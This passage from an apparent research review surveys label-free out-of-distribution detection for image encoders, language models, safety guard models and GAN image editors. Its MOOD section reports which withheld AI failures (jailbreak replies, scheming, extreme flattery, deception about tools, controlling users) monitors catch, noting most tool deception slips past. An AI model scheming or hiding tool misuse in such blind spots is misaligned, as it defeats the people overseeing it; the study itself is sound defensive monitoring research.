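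ReSCOPED's best-known result is on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. With features from the largest version of DINOv3 tested, it reached an AUROC of 0.943, close to earlier detectors that used class labels and retrained the whole network. With the two datasets swapped, the single Gaussian reached 0.970 and ReSCOPED 0.969. DUO's AUROCs on these two pairs were 0.657 and 0.876.

The comparison with DUO is uneven because DUO's diffusion models were trained only on the in-distribution dataset, while DINOv3 was trained on well over a billion images, which probably included most of the kinds of objects in CIFAR-100. As with the pretrained classifiers that Li and colleagues studied, some of the improvement may come from earlier training on classes that the test treats as unfamiliar.

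Many of the small image tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish between good detectors. Barkley and colleagues therefore added a harder one, with 200 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and two near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives the average AUROC over these two datasets for three sizes of DINOv3.

| Size of DINOv3 | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
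| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

Both detectors improved as the network grew, and the gap between them nearly disappeared. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less with larger networks, and report the same pattern for language models. The evidence for images is weaker than the number of pairings suggests, because it comes largely from these three sizes of one network, and the better detector was not the same at every size. On the nine easier image tests, the gap was only about 0.001 even with the small version.

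ReSCOPED also involves some tuning on OOD data. Barkley and colleagues used a test of SVHN against CelebA to choose the noise level at which its diffusion model is evaluated. They then kept that level fixed for every network and dataset, including text. Performance was similar over a broad range of noise levels, so the exact choice probably had little effect.

Both detectors use little enough compute to run on every request. Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, already computes the features they need when it reads a prompt. The single Gaussian needs no extra network. ReSCOPED uses a small network with about eight million parameters, which takes two minutes to train. Checking a prompt with it adds 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card before the language model starts to write a reply.

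### Whether this is still generative-model detection

A Gaussian fitted to features is technically a generative model, but it models the features φ(x) instead of the input x, so its samples are feature vectors. Many different images can have nearly the same features, and the Gaussian's density can't show which of them are more common.

Järve and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis, energy and nearest-neighbor scores as stand-ins for density estimation, because all of them measure how isolated a point is. On this view, the results above support density-based detection well but offer little evidence that an engineer needs a generative model of the images themselves. The best results come from combining a strong pretrained network with almost any reasonable measure of distance or density.

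The distinction is less clear for a language model. Qwen3 is a generative model of text, so a Gaussian fitted to its features relies on what a generative model has learned, although it does not use the probabilities that Qwen3 assigns to the text. DINOv3, by contrast, does not generate images or estimate their density.

### What the features leave out

Detection over features can fail if the encoder discards the information that distinguishes outliers from normal data. In the clearest case, the tumor test, all three scores had AUROCs of about 0.61 with features from DINO, which learned from ordinary photographs, and between 0.88 and 0.89 with features from Uni. The tissue images were the same, but DINO's features contained little usable information for telling tumors from healthy tissue.

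The failures can also be hard to predict. With MAE features and ImageNet as the in-distribution data, every score Ding and colleagues tried did worse than chance on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. With DINOv2 features, the single Gaussian that Barkley and colleagues tested separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.952 but from SVHN with only 0.829. A person would find SVHN's house numbers much easier than CIFAR-100's images to tell apart from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

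A better density model cannot recover information that the features lack. Javid and colleagues give an example in which in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 2 and 2.5. The encoder leaves in-distribution inputs unchanged and maps each OOD input x to 2(x − 2). Both groups then have features spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any detector that sees only the features has an AUROC of 0.5, even with a perfect density model.

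The two groups still differ in how strongly their features respond to a small change in the input. The response is twice as large for the OOD group, so the squared response is 4 for that group and 1 for the other. DUO's sensitivity measurement relies on this kind of difference, so it would not help with an encoder that responds equally to small changes in both groups.

An engineer can guard against these failures by choosing an encoder trained on similar material, as with the tissue images. But checking that the encoder captures the relevant differences requires examples of them, and a label-free detector is supposed to work without any. An engineer can use the oracle test described earlier to check whether an encoder's features separate two groups, but only after collecting the OOD group.

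## Detecting unfamiliar text with language models

Language models are the strongest case for label-free detection because they learn from unlabeled text, accept almost any input, and already compute the probabilities that a likelihood-based detector needs. They also complicate detection, since a detector can score the text a model receives, the text it writes, or both.

### Unfamiliar prompts, improbable outputs and wrong answers

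Unfamiliar prompts, improbable outputs and wrong outputs are easy to confuse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarizer trained on BBC news that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". The articles were unfamiliar and the summaries were wrong, but that sentence is common on news sites, so the model may well have given it a high probability.

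Unfamiliar input, improbable output and incorrect output can occur separately. An original line in a poem can be improbable without being a mistake, and a model can answer a familiar history question with a probable but false date. A translator trained on political speeches may translate a recipe well. OOD detection in the strict sense concerns only whether the input is unfamiliar. A company usually cares most about whether the output is correct. Perplexity is the easiest measurement to compute, but when computed on the output, it directly measures only how improbable that output is.

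### Perplexity across domains

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They gave it texts from other sources and used the perplexity of its summaries, given the source text, as the OOD score. The AUROC was 0.909 for Reddit posts and 0.851 for chat conversations, but only 0.665 for articles from 38 other news publications. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* it was 0.424, so summaries of these unfamiliar articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. Stock sentences like the one about copyright may partly explain this.

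The results were worse for an English-to-French translation model. The AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets and was below 0.4 for medical texts, software texts and film subtitles.

Ren and colleagues' alternative uses features that the model computes anyway. They average the encoder's final-layer vectors over all input tokens to get one vector per article, and do the same with the decoder's vectors for the summary. They then fit one normal distribution to the training articles' vectors and another to those of the reference summaries, and use the Mahalanobis distance from either as the OOD score. This is the label-free version of the distance, applied to token averages.

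A second version subtracts the distance from a background distribution fitted to C4, a large collection of web text:

relative distance = M_train(z) − M_background(z)

Suppose two articles both have a squared distance of 900 from the training data, but their squared distances from the background data are 950 and 700. The plain score is the same for both. The relative score subtracts the background distance, giving −50 and 200, so only the second article looks more like general web text than like BBC news. This method applies the background-model ratio from image detection to features.

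The table gives AUROCs for the summarizer. The last two columns are for chat conversations and Reddit posts.

| Score | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Other news | Chats | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| Distance, article features | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Relative distance, article features | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Distance, summary features | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
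| Relative distance, summary features | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that summary features worked better here because a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself, looks very different from the reference summaries. If so, the score partly detects bad outputs, not just unfamiliar inputs. For translation, input features usually worked better.

None of the scores detected legal texts as unfamiliar to the translator, and the relative distance on input features had an AUROC of only 0.389. Nearly half the distinct words in those texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set, so the texts may not have been very unfamiliar even though they came from a different collection.

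### Deciding when to decline

A system that rejects every unfamiliar input loses many good outputs. Ren and colleagues therefore studied selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds those likely to be bad. For example, it might hide a summary or turn off translation for that input.

Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. Agreement between these ratings and each score was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. On BBC articles, τ for perplexity was 0.256. Ignoring ties, the summary with lower perplexity was rated higher in about 63% of pairs. Perplexity was least informative about quality on chat conversations, the kind of input where a warning would be most useful. There τ fell to 0.068, or about 53% of pairs.

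The relative distance had the opposite weakness. On summary features, its τ was 0.385 across all four sources but only 0.053 on BBC articles alone. It could predict that the model would do worse on chats than on news, but gave almost no information about which BBC summaries were bad.

Because the two scores complement each other, Ren and colleagues combined them by adding their percentile ranks. For example, a summary with a higher perplexity than 30% of the others and a higher OOD score than 80% totals 110. The system declines the summaries with the highest totals first. Combining the scores raised τ across all sources to 0.415, from 0.300 with perplexity alone. The improvement is useful but modest, since the combined score still puts nearly 30% of pairs in the wrong order.

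As the system declined more inputs, it rejected Reddit posts and chats first. It kept nearly all the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles until it was declining over 30% of all inputs. A strict OOD detector would have rejected many of these articles, even though their summaries were usually better than those of chats and Reddit posts.

For translation, the OOD score was better than perplexity for selecting inputs to decline only when the system declined more than about 65% of them. A system meant to answer most requests would do better with perplexity, or with the combined score, which outperformed both at almost every decline rate.

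### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many companies start with a general language model and fine-tune it on their own text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the two models together:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio suggests an OOD input. Using the base model in the numerator means assuming that unfamiliar inputs are ordinary human language, which is much more realistic than Bishop's assumption that they are random strings.

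Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal documents receives a short recipe request and a long paragraph from a contract. The base model gives the recipe request a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the contract paragraph 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2⁻⁶⁵ and 2⁻³⁴⁰. Raw likelihood ranks the recipe request as far more familiar because it is shorter. Dividing the base model's probability by the fine-tuned model's gives 32 for the recipe request and 2⁻⁶⁰ for the contract paragraph, which correctly ranks the recipe request as less familiar.

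Text length had an equally strong effect in the experiments. With long newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data and short movie-review sentences as the OOD data, raw likelihood from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio reached 1.000. The comparison exaggerates the ratio's benefit because it used the likelihood of the whole text. Perplexity, which normalizes for length, would have removed much of the problem. A feature-distance method also reached 1.000 on the same test.

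Tests with requests to digital assistants are more informative because the in-distribution and OOD requests are similar in kind. Using the same model, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.993 on SNIPS and 0.917 on CLINC150, compared with 0.912 and 0.821 for raw likelihood. On CLINC150, a detector that used the labels of the 150 known intents reached 0.982. Labels can therefore help a good deal, at least for an assistant with many well-defined tasks.

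The assumption that OOD text is ordinary language can also fail. Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on spam after fine-tuning only on legitimate messages. On the Enron email collection, the ratio scored 0.991 and raw likelihood only 0.721. On text messages, raw likelihood did better, scoring 0.960 against 0.866 for the ratio. Many of the spam texts contain misspelled words, so the base model also assigns them low probability, and dividing that by the fine-tuned model's probability removes some of the evidence that they are OOD.

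The hardest tests involved questions outside a specialized model's subject. MetaMath is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve math problems. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a question about whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated percentages of states and concluded "The answer is: 30". Because the question is short and contains little for a detector to use, they also computed the ratio for MetaMath's answer.

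| Model and unfamiliar questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math model, reading comprehension | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.739 |
| Math model, yes-or-no questions | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Math model, everyday physical tasks | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Legal model, reading comprehension | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.392 |
| Legal model, yes-or-no questions | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
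| Legal model, everyday physical tasks | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The figures are AUROCs. Scoring the answer given the question worked best for the math model and worst for the legal model. Scoring the answer alone was better than chance every time, but an engineer could learn this only by testing on unfamiliar questions. Scoring the answer also requires generating it before deciding whether to reject the question, so rejection saves no computation and the decision comes too late if the model can take actions.

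### What averaging over tokens hides

Perplexity and the feature scores of Ren and colleagues share the weakness of averaging over tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts whose tokens have two features each. In-distribution texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is near (0, 0) in both cases, so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

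AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, it gives each token vector z_s the weight

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ exp(β w·z_r)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The setting β controls how strongly the average favors tokens that point along w. AP-OOD projects the weighted average onto w and compares the result with the same quantity for the whole training set. It repeats this for many directions and adds up the squared differences.

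With w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example above, the projections of the in-distribution tokens are 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a projection of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The squared difference from the training value is about 3.7 for OOD texts and near zero for in-distribution ones. If β is 0, all tokens have the same weight, and with a full set of directions the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

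Training finds directions that keep the squared differences small on in-distribution text, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. Training uses no OOD examples, but Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of directions by testing detection on outside text, such as C4, so the method is not strictly label-free.

With article features from the same kind of summarizer that Ren and colleagues studied, AP-OOD averaged an AUROC of 0.989 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, AP-OOD reached 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance.

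AP-OOD's advantage is less certain with summary features. Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.627 for the Mahalanobis distance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, but Ren and colleagues had reported 0.944. AP-OOD's result of 0.935 is much better than the first figure and slightly worse than the second.

The two papers' results for perplexity differ even more in translation. On software texts, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.343, while Hofmann and colleagues measured 0.913. Both teams trained the same type of network on the same dataset, but Ren and colleagues trained theirs for two million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. The shorter training may explain some of the gap, since partly trained image models sometimes detect unfamiliar data better than fully trained ones.

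In Hofmann and colleagues' translation tests, perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.723, within the 0.692 to 0.774 range of the scores based on output features. They explain that a sentence has relatively few good translations, so a surprising output is more likely to indicate a problem. An article has many good summaries, so a summary can be surprising just because it is one of many reasonable wordings.

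Besides task-specific summarizers and translators, Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small general language model trained on the Pile, a broad public collection of text. For this model, they scored the input text directly and generated no output. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 4chan | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
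| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Posts from Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance on four of the five datasets, the opposite of the result for summarization. Its performance ranged from nearly perfect on Twitter posts to slightly worse than chance on annual reports. Annual reports repeat a lot of standard wording, which may make them easy to predict even for a model that has seen few of them.

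AP-OOD's lead over perplexity nearly disappears at a practical threshold. When each method was set to accept 95% of familiar text, AP-OOD also accepted 56% of unfamiliar text on average, compared with 59% for perplexity. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD had a much higher AUROC but accepted 88% of the posts, while perplexity accepted 73%. The higher AUROC there helps only if a system can tolerate wrongly flagging more than 5% of familiar text.

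Pythia-160M is also far smaller than the models people use today. The label-free tests on Qwen3 described earlier used a larger model, but they treated particular sets of requests as the in-distribution data. Hofmann and colleagues leave large general-purpose models to future work, partly because it is hard to decide what is familiar to a model trained on so much text.

Computing time should not be an obstacle to using AP-OOD. It checked a batch of 32 articles in 6.6 milliseconds, while the language model took about 35 seconds to write their summaries. A detector that uses only an article's features can reject the article before the model starts writing a summary.

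### Modeling only safe text

Researchers have also applied OOD detection to safety. The usual safeguard is a guard model, a classifier trained on labeled safe and unsafe conversations to screen a language model's inputs or outputs. It may miss kinds of harm absent from its training data. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose modeling only safe text and flagging whatever departs from it.

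T3 starts with about 40,000 ordinary prompts and replies from three public instruction datasets, which serve as reference texts. Three text encoders each turn every text into a vector, and T3 takes four measurements of a new prompt for each encoder. It draws a ball around each reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbor among the reference texts, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many it falls inside. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the other prompts under test, and records whether this ball contains any reference texts and what share of them it contains. The three encoders together give 12 numbers per prompt.

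T3 fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the four measurements of safe text, and flags prompts whose measurements are unusual. Two of the measurements depend on the other prompts in the test. If many harmful prompts in a benchmark resemble one another, the balls around them will be small and contain few safe texts, which could make these prompts easier to detect than a single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic.

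Ganguly and colleagues report false alarms as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The table compares the support vector machine version of the detector with PolyGuard, a guard model.

| Source of harmful text | T3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5% | 22.2% |
| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 17.2% | 54.5% |
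| AdvBench, harmful requests | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails, harmful requests | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest, harmful requests | 87.6% | 87.1% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold reduction from the best alternative, a guard model with 75.2%. But their results also include Perspective API, a commercial service with 51.7%, which makes the reduction about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective API had fewer false alarms than T3, at 14.1%.

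The safe and harmful texts in these tests came from different sources. The safe texts were held-out instructions and replies, while OffensEval's harmful texts were social media posts. A detector could do well by telling posts from instructions without recognizing anything offensive. The 2.0% therefore measures how often T3 flags ordinary instructions, not how often it would flag harmless social media posts.

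The same problem affects the multilingual results. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to English text, and on one benchmark it detected toxic text in 14 languages with AUROCs of about 0.98. Because the safe prompts came from the English reference collection, a detector that flagged all non-English text would also get a high AUROC on the non-English tests. Testing whether T3 recognizes harm in Japanese requires harmless Japanese prompts too.

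### Whether harmful text is atypical

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they have to deviate from natural language. That may be true of some attacks, but a person can also ask for something harmful in plain, grammatical sentences. BeaverTails and XSTest consist largely of such requests, and the AUROCs on them were 0.608 and 0.580, not far above chance, which fits this objection.

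They tested the limits of the idea on an Anthropic dataset of paired replies, treating the reply people preferred in each pair as safe and the one they rejected as harmful. Every method they tried, including T3, did about as well as guessing. The two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words, and many of the preferred ones contained profanity. As with the contaminated datasets discussed earlier, a detector trained on a single in-distribution collection cannot learn to reject harmful text if the collection includes it.

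However, T3 did well on one set of harmful requests that others had designed to look like innocent questions, with an AUROC of 0.98 and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. Text that looks safe to a human reader can still differ from safe text in an encoder's features. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions of feature space, and recommend combining it with a method that reasons about the purpose of borderline requests.

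Safe text can be atypical too. OR-Bench tests whether safeguards refuse safe prompts that sound dangerous. T3's two versions had false-alarm rates of 22% and 25% on it, compared with 53% for PolyGuard and 15% for Llama Guard, another guard model.

### Failures withheld from a guard model

Feng and colleagues keep the guard model and add an OOD detector to it. Their benchmark, MOOD, published in May 2026, tests monitors on seven kinds of failure excluded from the training data. These are replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code, attempts to control the user, and two forms of deception about the use of software tools.

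The guard model learns from about 85,000 conversations with safe and unsafe labels. Feng and colleagues test two main OOD detectors. The first fine-tunes a language model on the safe conversations and uses its perplexity. The second fits a normal distribution to the guard model's activations at the last token of each safe conversation and uses the Mahalanobis distance. They add the scores together:

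S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce the detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice does not depend on the withheld failures. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught with the nine-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2.

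| Withheld failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
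| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues summarize this as an increase in average recall from 39% to 45%. Their averages also include familiar unsafe conversations, and every combination in the table catches about 91% of those. Over the seven withheld failures alone, the average rises from 31% to 39%, a slightly larger gain from a lower starting point.

The results behind the average are also uneven. The detectors helped most with jailbreaks, while every combination missed over 90% of the insecure code and of both forms of deception about tools. Many of the words in flattering replies are unusual, which raises the perplexity of the whole conversation. A false statement about a tool may involve only a few unusual tokens in a long conversation, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes their effect.

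Feng and colleagues also compared adding detectors with using a bigger guard model. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, another family of language models, had an average recall of 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors. A guard model with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0% alone. The smaller model with detectors did only slightly better, but it should take much less compute to run.

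For Gemma 2, by contrast, the smallest version with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the largest guard model alone. Adding both detectors to that largest model raised its average by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit it.

The Mahalanobis result is only weak evidence for label-free detection, because the activations came from a guard model that had learned from safety labels. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original pretrained model, average recall was between 39.3% and 40.0%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. Perplexity reached 43.1% without using the guard model's activations, although someone still had to select the safe conversations for training. At a stricter threshold, with false alarms on 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, perplexity added 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.3.

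Two alternatives that need less compute did poorly. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because the models' scores were highly correlated. The other method prompted an instruction-tuned model to rate its certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable. It caught 10% of unsafe conversations on average with the middle-sized Gemma 2, and none with several other models.

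More varied training data also helped with only some failures. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven withheld failures and tested them on the seventh. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between test sets, they compared each model's catches with the combined catches of guard models that had each seen only one extra failure. Training on all six clearly helped the models detect scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference for most of the other failures.

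### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes a kind of test that the multilingual experiments with T3 lacked. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and measured how many each monitor flagged, using the threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. The guard model alone flagged none. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance.

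The Mahalanobis detector correctly flagged Swahili as out-of-distribution. But a limit on false alarms applies only to traffic like the data used to set it. A company that launched this monitor in Kenya would block or send for review nearly every conversation in Swahili, even if none were harmful. Where real failures are rare, false alarms would outnumber them even without a new language.

The guard model's perfect result doesn't show that it understands Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so a model that treats all Swahili text as safe would get the same result.

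Adding just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false-alarm rate to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. A few examples can have a large effect because the detector measures squared distance relative to the variance of the reference data. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in English and Swahili shifts it by 50, giving a squared distance of 2,500. Adding 20 Swahili examples to 10,000 English ones raises the feature's variance to about 6, which reduces the squared distance to about 420.

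By the same calculation, the larger variance should also make the detector less sensitive to anything else that shifts that feature, which could include harmful conversations in Swahili. The stable recall does not rule this out, because none of the seven failures was in Swahili. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have verified that the inputs are harmless. For this language they needed only 20 examples, but someone first had to notice the problem and check the conversations. Even then, 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%.

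## Unfamiliar pictures in image editing

An image editor can also receive unfamiliar inputs, and most of the published failures come from editors built on GANs between 2019 and 2023.

### Editing through a latent code

A GAN's generator G turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into a picture. Moving the code in certain directions changes one attribute of the picture, such as a person's age or smile. To edit an existing photograph, the editor first needs a code that reproduces it. This step is called GAN inversion, and Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, define it as

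z* = argmin_z ℓ(G(z), x)

Here x is the photograph, and ℓ measures the difference between two pictures, using either their pixels or the activations of an image network. Some methods search for the code through many small adjustments. Others train an encoder to propose it in one pass, or use the encoder's proposal as the start of a search. The editor then moves the code and generates again:

edited picture = G(z* + αn)

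The direction n corresponds to an attribute, and α sets the strength of the edit. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) finds the direction for eyeglasses by drawing a boundary between the codes of faces with and without glasses. Moving a code perpendicular to that boundary adds or removes glasses.

Most of these editors use StyleGAN, whose face version was trained on 70,000 aligned photographs. StyleGAN converts its random input into a style code of 512 numbers and feeds the same code to each of its 18 layers. Many editors instead give each layer its own code. With 9,216 numbers in total, the generated image can match a photograph much more closely.

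### Hats, microphones and off-center faces

*Editing Out-of-domain GAN Inversion via Differential Activations* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs of people with a lion hat and a microphone. Inversion removed or distorted these objects before any attribute was edited. Song and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the generator's training pictures and the photographs.

An ordinary face can be unfamiliar to a model if it is in an unusual position. Kang, Kim and Cho (2021) found in *GAN Inversion for Out-of-Range Images with Geometric Transformations* that earlier methods gave unacceptable results on shifted, rotated or rescaled faces, because the training photographs were all aligned. Aligning the photograph first can help, but in one of their examples the alignment software failed because the picture cut off too much of the face.

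A classifier's confidence can't be used to detect unfamiliar pictures here, because the generator has no classes. Classifiers may help find the editing directions, but they only distinguish attributes such as smiling and not smiling. Even a classifier trained to recognize faces would correctly find a face in a picture of a person in a lion hat, so it wouldn't flag the picture as unfamiliar.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

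The difference that remains between a photograph and its reproduction after inversion could serve as an OOD score. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) measured this difference for a face generator on 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, and on altered versions of a face. They also recorded how far each picture's code lay from the average code. The table gives averages for the five categories.

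| Picture | Reconstruction loss | Distance from average code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Face at half size | 0.225 | 38.04 |
| Face shifted left | 0.406 | 44.12 |
| Face upside down | 0.599 | 42.93 |
| Face shifted right | 0.782 | 48.56 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

The loss separates ordinary faces from the other categories except the half-size face, which has a lower loss than the average ordinary face. Yet Abdal and colleagues describe its reproduction as blurry and missing many details. The loss may be low because a smaller face contains less detail to get wrong, much as simple images are easier for a diffusion model to restore.

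Distance from the average code does better. It is about 31 for ordinary faces, between 38 and 49 for the altered ones in the table, and above 70 for everything else. This score resembles the label-free Mahalanobis distance but gives every direction equal weight. The evidence is thin because Abdal and colleagues tested few pictures and did not evaluate the distance as a detector. Computing the distance also requires a slow search for each picture's code, which took 290 seconds per picture when Zhu and colleagues timed it.

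### Why a good match can mislead

As with an autoencoder, reconstruction error becomes less informative as the code gets larger. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, and a generator can only produce pictures whose second number is 0. Its closest match to the picture (0.5, 3) is (0.5, 0), and the error of 3 clearly shows that the picture is unusual. Now suppose the code includes an extra number, which the generator copies into the second position. The generator can then reproduce every picture, so the error is always 0. Only the code still shows that the picture is unusual, because it contains a 3 where the codes of familiar pictures contain a 0.

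A larger code also makes editing harder. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) describe a distortion–editability trade-off. Codes close to those used in StyleGAN's training are easier to edit but reproduce photographs less faithfully. In one demonstration, they generated a picture of a car from an ordinary code and edited it successfully. They then inverted the picture into a separate code for each layer. The reproduction looked much the same, but the same edits now warped the car. The generator had made the original picture, so the failure came from the choice of code, not from an unfamiliar picture.

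Zhu and colleagues measured the trade-off by gradually enlarging the code with inputs that StyleGAN normally fills with random noise. The average squared error on faces fell about 180-fold, from 0.068 to 0.00038, but pictures generated from blends of two codes became less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) rose from 41.9 to 58.3. By the end, the encoder supplied 181,920 numbers to reproduce a picture made of 196,608, so the generator had to contribute very little.

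The face generator reproduced the cats in the earlier table reasonably well, but when Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of pictures from different non-face categories, outlines of human faces appeared. They conjecture that the early layers still produce a face and the later layers paint over it.

Restricting the code makes the error useful for detection again. When Zhu and colleagues penalized codes outside the usual range of a face generator, the outline of a face remained visible in its reproduction of a bedroom. But their restricted method reproduced ordinary faces less accurately, with an average squared error of 0.053, compared with 0.026 for the *Image2StyleGAN* search. A threshold on the error would have to allow for these larger errors on familiar photographs.

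Adjusting the generator itself can also produce a close match. *Make It So* (Bhattad, Shah and colleagues, 2023) adapted a generator trained only on bedrooms until it reproduced individual photographs of faces and cars. Edits made with an earlier method of this kind added wall-like patterns to the background and bed-like patterns to the foreground. *Make It So* avoided these patterns and could relight or recolor the faces and cars realistically.

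Edits of unfamiliar pictures can therefore succeed, and a detector that rejected every face sent to the bedroom editor would have blocked some successful edits. The evidence is limited to selected pictures and to edits that affect the whole image, and the method did not work in reverse, with a face generator and pictures of rooms. The tenfold improvement in editing quality that Bhattad and colleagues report comes from edits of generated bedrooms, not of unfamiliar pictures.

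### Density from another model

A GAN provides no usable likelihood for a photograph, so setting a density threshold for a GAN editor requires another model. Tov and colleagues point out that even the distribution of StyleGAN's style codes has no known formula. But the generator can produce any number of these codes, so fitting a density model to them is straightforward.

Some editors already favor typical codes. Kang and colleagues transform part of the code so that they can measure its values in standard deviations, then clip any value more than five standard deviations from the center. Tov and colleagues train a second network to distinguish their encoder's codes from genuine ones, which pushes the encoder toward typical codes. Both methods aim to make pictures easier to edit, but the same measurements could instead trigger a warning, for example when many values need clipping.

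A detector could also compute a Mahalanobis distance using a pretrained image network's features instead of the codes. It could then check a photograph before the slow inversion step, though it might miss a small object like an earring.

### Marking unfamiliar regions

Several editing methods locate problem areas within a picture instead of assessing it as a whole. This suits photographs like the one with the lion hat, where most of the face is familiar.

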